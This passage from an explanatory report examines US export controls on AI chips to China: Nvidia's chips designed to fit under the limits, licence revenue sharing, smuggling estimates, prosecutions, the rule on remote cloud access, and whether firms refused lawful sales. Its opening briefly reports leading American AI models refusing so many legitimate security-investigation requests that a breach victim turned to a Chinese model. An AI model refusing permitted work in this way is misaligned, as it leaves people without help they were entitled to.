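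The effect of a refusal also depends on what the customer wanted. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 for ordinary programming could switch the same evening to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which remained on sale. By the government's own account, no other model could substitute for Mythos 5 in hacking, so withholding it deprived the buyer of that capability until another developer caught up. Safeguards can also push legitimate users towards rivals. The senators report that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused too many of its requests.

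## AI chip exports

Unlike a developer that sells API access, a chipmaker loses control of its product on delivery. Companies need thousands of specialised chips to train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Until 2022 it could sell its best chips to nearly any Chinese company without a licence. Since October of that year the US government has set numerical limits on what can go to China, and it has revised them several times. Officials said the purpose was to keep China from using American chips to develop advanced AI for its armed forces. Chipmakers could therefore sell everything the limits allowed, or also hold back permitted sales that would defeat that purpose.

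### Chips made to fit the first limits

In August 2022 officials used an is-informed letter to restrict Nvidia's two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a general rule on 7 October. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of these limits:

- a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with
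- a data link to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second

The second limit mattered mainly for training, because thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and must constantly exchange results.

The A100 had a processing score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing score but a link speed of 400. In early 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. The modified chips were still very useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones when it came out in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

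The government closed this gap a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test, renamed the score "total processing performance", and added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density stops a seller from avoiding the limit by splitting a large chip into several small ones. For data-centre chips, the new limits worked roughly like this:

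| Total processing performance | Restricted if performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | anything |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | not restricted |

A separate rule extended licence requirements for chipmaking equipment, which already applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

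### How the H20 met the 2023 limits

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, could do 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance was therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, which was 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Its area was 814 square millimetres, so its performance density was 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with that total processing performance. If the total had been 2,400, the density limit would have dropped to 1.6 and Nvidia would have needed a licence.

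The 2023 limits did not cover the speed at which a chip reads its memory, and there the H20 beat the H100.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can answer users, because the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read those weights at most 48 times a second. An H20 can read them 57 times, which makes it about a fifth faster for a single user. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in November 2023 that the H20 would run language models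 over 20 per cent faster than the H100. The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them and the H20 runs out of processing power first. For training, a developer would need between six and seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100.

SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China in 2024, worth over $12 billion. Nvidia's total revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

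It is debatable whether the H20 defied the spirit of the rule. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could still do AI with it, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But about a week later she said Nvidia could and should sell China AI chips other than the most powerful ones. Nvidia could fairly read the second statement as permission. AMD, its main American rival, designed a less powerful chip for China and reportedly asked the government about it first. Officials told AMD in early 2024 that the chip was still too powerful to sell without a licence.

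Raimondo's warning that the government would act "the very next day" did not come true either. Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025, well over a year after introducing it. A company that believed the warning would have had little reason to design such a chip, but Nvidia judged the risk correctly for long enough to earn billions.

### Licences for a share of the revenue

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and orders. Nvidia had designed the chip around one country's restrictions, so it could not easily sell the H20 elsewhere.

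In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Critics pointed out that American law forbids charging a fee for an export licence application. The payment also did not limit what the chips could do in China. Any danger that justified blocking H20 sales in April remained in August, so a chipmaker trying to follow the purpose of the controls could no longer tell what that purpose was.

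Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the far stronger H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia had designed chips to meet the limits in 2022 and 2023, but this time the government set the limits to allow chips already on sale.

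An exporter has to show that Americans can buy as many of the chips as they want, and may send China no more than half the number it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Officials still presume they will refuse sales to Chinese companies outside China, a stricter policy than the one for Chinese companies inside it.

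In the same document, BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when officials promise to consider each case. Many sellers had evidently not applied while they expected a refusal. As with arms, counts of refused licences miss this deterrent effect.

By December 2026 Nvidia was still selling China little or nothing for its data centres. Its forecast for the current quarter assumed no such revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Congress was also close to acting. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act, part of the Senate's annual defence bill, would write the administration's ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures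 on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) explains that the ban would cover Blackwell, the generation after the H200, but the H200 would stay available case by case.

### Chips that reached China unlawfully

Some restricted chips reached China anyway. Nobody can count them directly, so researchers have tried to estimate the number from incomplete evidence.

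- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, drew on press reports and other public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China unlawfully in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000.
- The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people involved in the trade. It reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restriction on the H20.
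- SemiAnalysis used its own data to estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The third estimate is given in electrical power, 1.5 gigawatts, rather than in chips. That would be 750,000 to a million chips if each one, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts. The estimate covers all the years of the controls, so it does not contradict the figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

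If all 140,000 unlawful chips were as powerful as an H100, together they had a total processing performance of about 2.2 billion. A million H20s add up to about 2.4 billion. On these figures, China got roughly as much processing power in 2024 from chips that Nvidia had designed to be legal as from chips exported unlawfully, although the range for the unlawful chips is wide enough that they could have supplied more.

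Prosecutors brought several large cases in 2025 and 2026.

| Announced | Accused | Amount, according to prosecutors | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Singapore | Three men, for fraud over where servers were going | $390 million | Charges |
| August 2025, California | Two people behind an export firm | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges |
| November 2025, Florida | Four people | About 400 A100 chips shipped | Charges |
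| December 2025, Texas | A company and its owner | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas; over $50 million in chips and cash seized |
| March 2026, New York | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, with at least $510 million worth diverted to China in a few weeks of 2025 | Charges against the individuals, not the company |

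Before the last case, the sums in court cases were small compared with the estimates. At roughly $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. In May 2025, three months after the Singapore charges, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of diversion.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the export controls assume somebody can verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. They therefore gave Nvidia little help with these checks. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of a defence bill, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps verify whether they have been diverted, such as a location check or regular inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security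 Act*, objects that the Act asks only for "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the need for surprise is familiar from nuclear inspections.

### Limits for whole countries

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to reduce diversion by limiting how many chips most of the world could buy. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which also contained the short-lived control on model weights, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. Every other country could buy chips with a combined total processing performance of up to 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000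 H100s, though data-centre operators that BIS had approved could import more.

Small orders fell outside the caps under a separate exception, which let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also told cloud companies to treat a request for help training a very large model as a warning sign if the customer was headquartered in certain countries.

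Nvidia publicly attacked the caps, which never took effect. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. The government caused some confusion when it withdrew the rule in May 2025, because the rule it had stopped enforcing restated that duty. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, discusses whether Chinese AI companies had used the gap to buy Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

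BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. Exporters unsure of the law in 2025 could have asked for a licence or waited, so any that shipped instead chose to make the sale despite their doubts.

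### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could use chips without owning them by renting time over the internet on a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia. Until November 2026 the government generally treated this as lawful. Chinese technology companies trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, became a large customer of foreign data centres. Reuters reported in 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted chips or models through cloud services, and that some had named Amazon's services. Amazon replied that it followed the applicable laws.

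In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai AI company had gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia defended the arrangement, which required no licence, as compliant. American officials also looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that the chips had been diverted. It was checking whether they had stayed outside China, which was all the law required.

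The rule in force since 19 November 2026 made licensing depend on who benefits from the chips. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on applications case by case. The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that buys chips for other customers and later takes on large Chinese ones must also get a licence. This makes it one of the few export rules to govern what a buyer does with goods it already has.

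Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance above 12 million, counted across data centres that work as a single network. That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined score of about 32 million, so a Chinese company repeating that training run abroad at the same speed would need its supplier to have a licence. A developer could stay under the limit and do the same amount of computing with about 760 chips, but it would take about five months instead of two.

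Data centres that already served Chinese customers at this scale must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos on shopping and social media sites. Because of the risk of diversion, it also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter reports the sale. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

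The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would bring remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises such companies, considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may still change.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks of the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Some of it may resume if licences are granted. But the same companies had been willing to do this business on 18 November, when the chip controls had already had the same purpose for four years and only the law was about to change.

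### Whether anyone refused a lawful sale

No chip company is publicly known to have refused a lawful and profitable sale to a Chinese customer on principle, as Leybold did when it declined to sell vacuum pumps to Israel. No cloud company is known to have refused to rent chips to a Chinese customer on principle either. Where sales stopped, the cause was an export rule, a government letter or intervention by Chinese officials.

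Such refusals could have happened quietly, because companies do not publish lists of the customers they reject. However, Nvidia would have had good reason to publicise a refusal while Congress was considering tougher laws. Huang gave no such example in the passages that IANS quotes from his prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He had resigned as chief executive in November, days before the new rule, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

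The closest a cloud company has come to a principled refusal involved Israel, not China. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. No law required this, but Microsoft said the use broke its terms of service, which bar mass surveillance of civilians. The decision followed a newspaper investigation and employee protests, as Erickson's account of scandal would predict. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

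Refusing to sell to China should have been fairly cheap for chipmakers. Demand for Nvidia's best chips has exceeded supply for years, so the company could have sold much of what it withheld from China to other buyers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, with hardly any of it from Chinese data centres. But only China wanted the H20, so by designing it Nvidia created revenue that it could keep only by continuing to sell to China.

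Public support for restraint was unlikely to earn Nvidia more business, because voters do not buy data-centre chips and Nvidia's largest customers had no stake in whether it also sold to ByteDance. In a survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on 3 December, 57 per cent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 per cent opposed them.

### Whether refusing builds up competitors

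Nvidia's main argument for selling is that China will get AI chips either way. If American companies refuse, it says, Chinese buyers will pay Huawei and other domestic makers, which will use the money to improve until they can compete with Nvidia everywhere. Developers around the world may then write their software for Chinese chips. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and state support to develop faster. In terms of the earlier inequality, Nvidia is claiming that each refusal raises the chance that a rival will supply the next buyer.

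Some evidence supports him. Huang put Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips at about 95 per cent before the controls and said in October 2025 that it had fallen to zero. Huawei began selling large systems that link hundreds of its own chips to compensate for each chip being weaker, and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025. When Washington moved to allow H20 sales again that summer, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chip. Reinsch's examples of satellites and night-vision equipment also support him.

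China wanted its own chips long before the US export controls of 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its industrial policy in 2015, and Huawei launched its first AI chip for data centres before the controls. Sales of Nvidia's best chips did not prevent any of this. China's refusal of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 can also be read as evidence that selling more American chips would not have kept China dependent on them, since the government seemed prepared to tell companies to do without chips they could legally buy.

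Chinese manufacturers have also been limited by production capacity rather than demand. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia had been expected to sell China five times as many H20s in 2024. Many of Huawei's chips contained parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had unknowingly made for it through an intermediary, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei had obtained over two million of these. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit how fast China can replace these parts, so extra orders raise Huawei's profits without giving it the machines it needs to fill them.

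Chinese companies' behaviour is the strongest evidence that no substitute for Nvidia chips was readily available. They rented the chips in other countries and paid smugglers for them, which companies with an adequate supplier at home would have had little reason to do. By SemiAnalysis's count, they had $12.58 billion of cloud business at stake when the November rule appeared. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the rule by moving training back to China while running finished models abroad, which would increase demand for domestic chips. That would support part of Nvidia's argument, but the developers would be switching because they had lost access to better chips.

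The argument is therefore more convincing for a chip like the H20, which Huawei could roughly match, than for Blackwell, which no Chinese company could. It is also about what all American suppliers should do together. If Nvidia alone had refused to sell the H800, AMD could have tried to take the orders, and Nvidia would have lost the revenue without keeping many chips out of China. A licence rule binds both companies, so fear of being undercut by an American rival cannot explain Nvidia's opposition to one.
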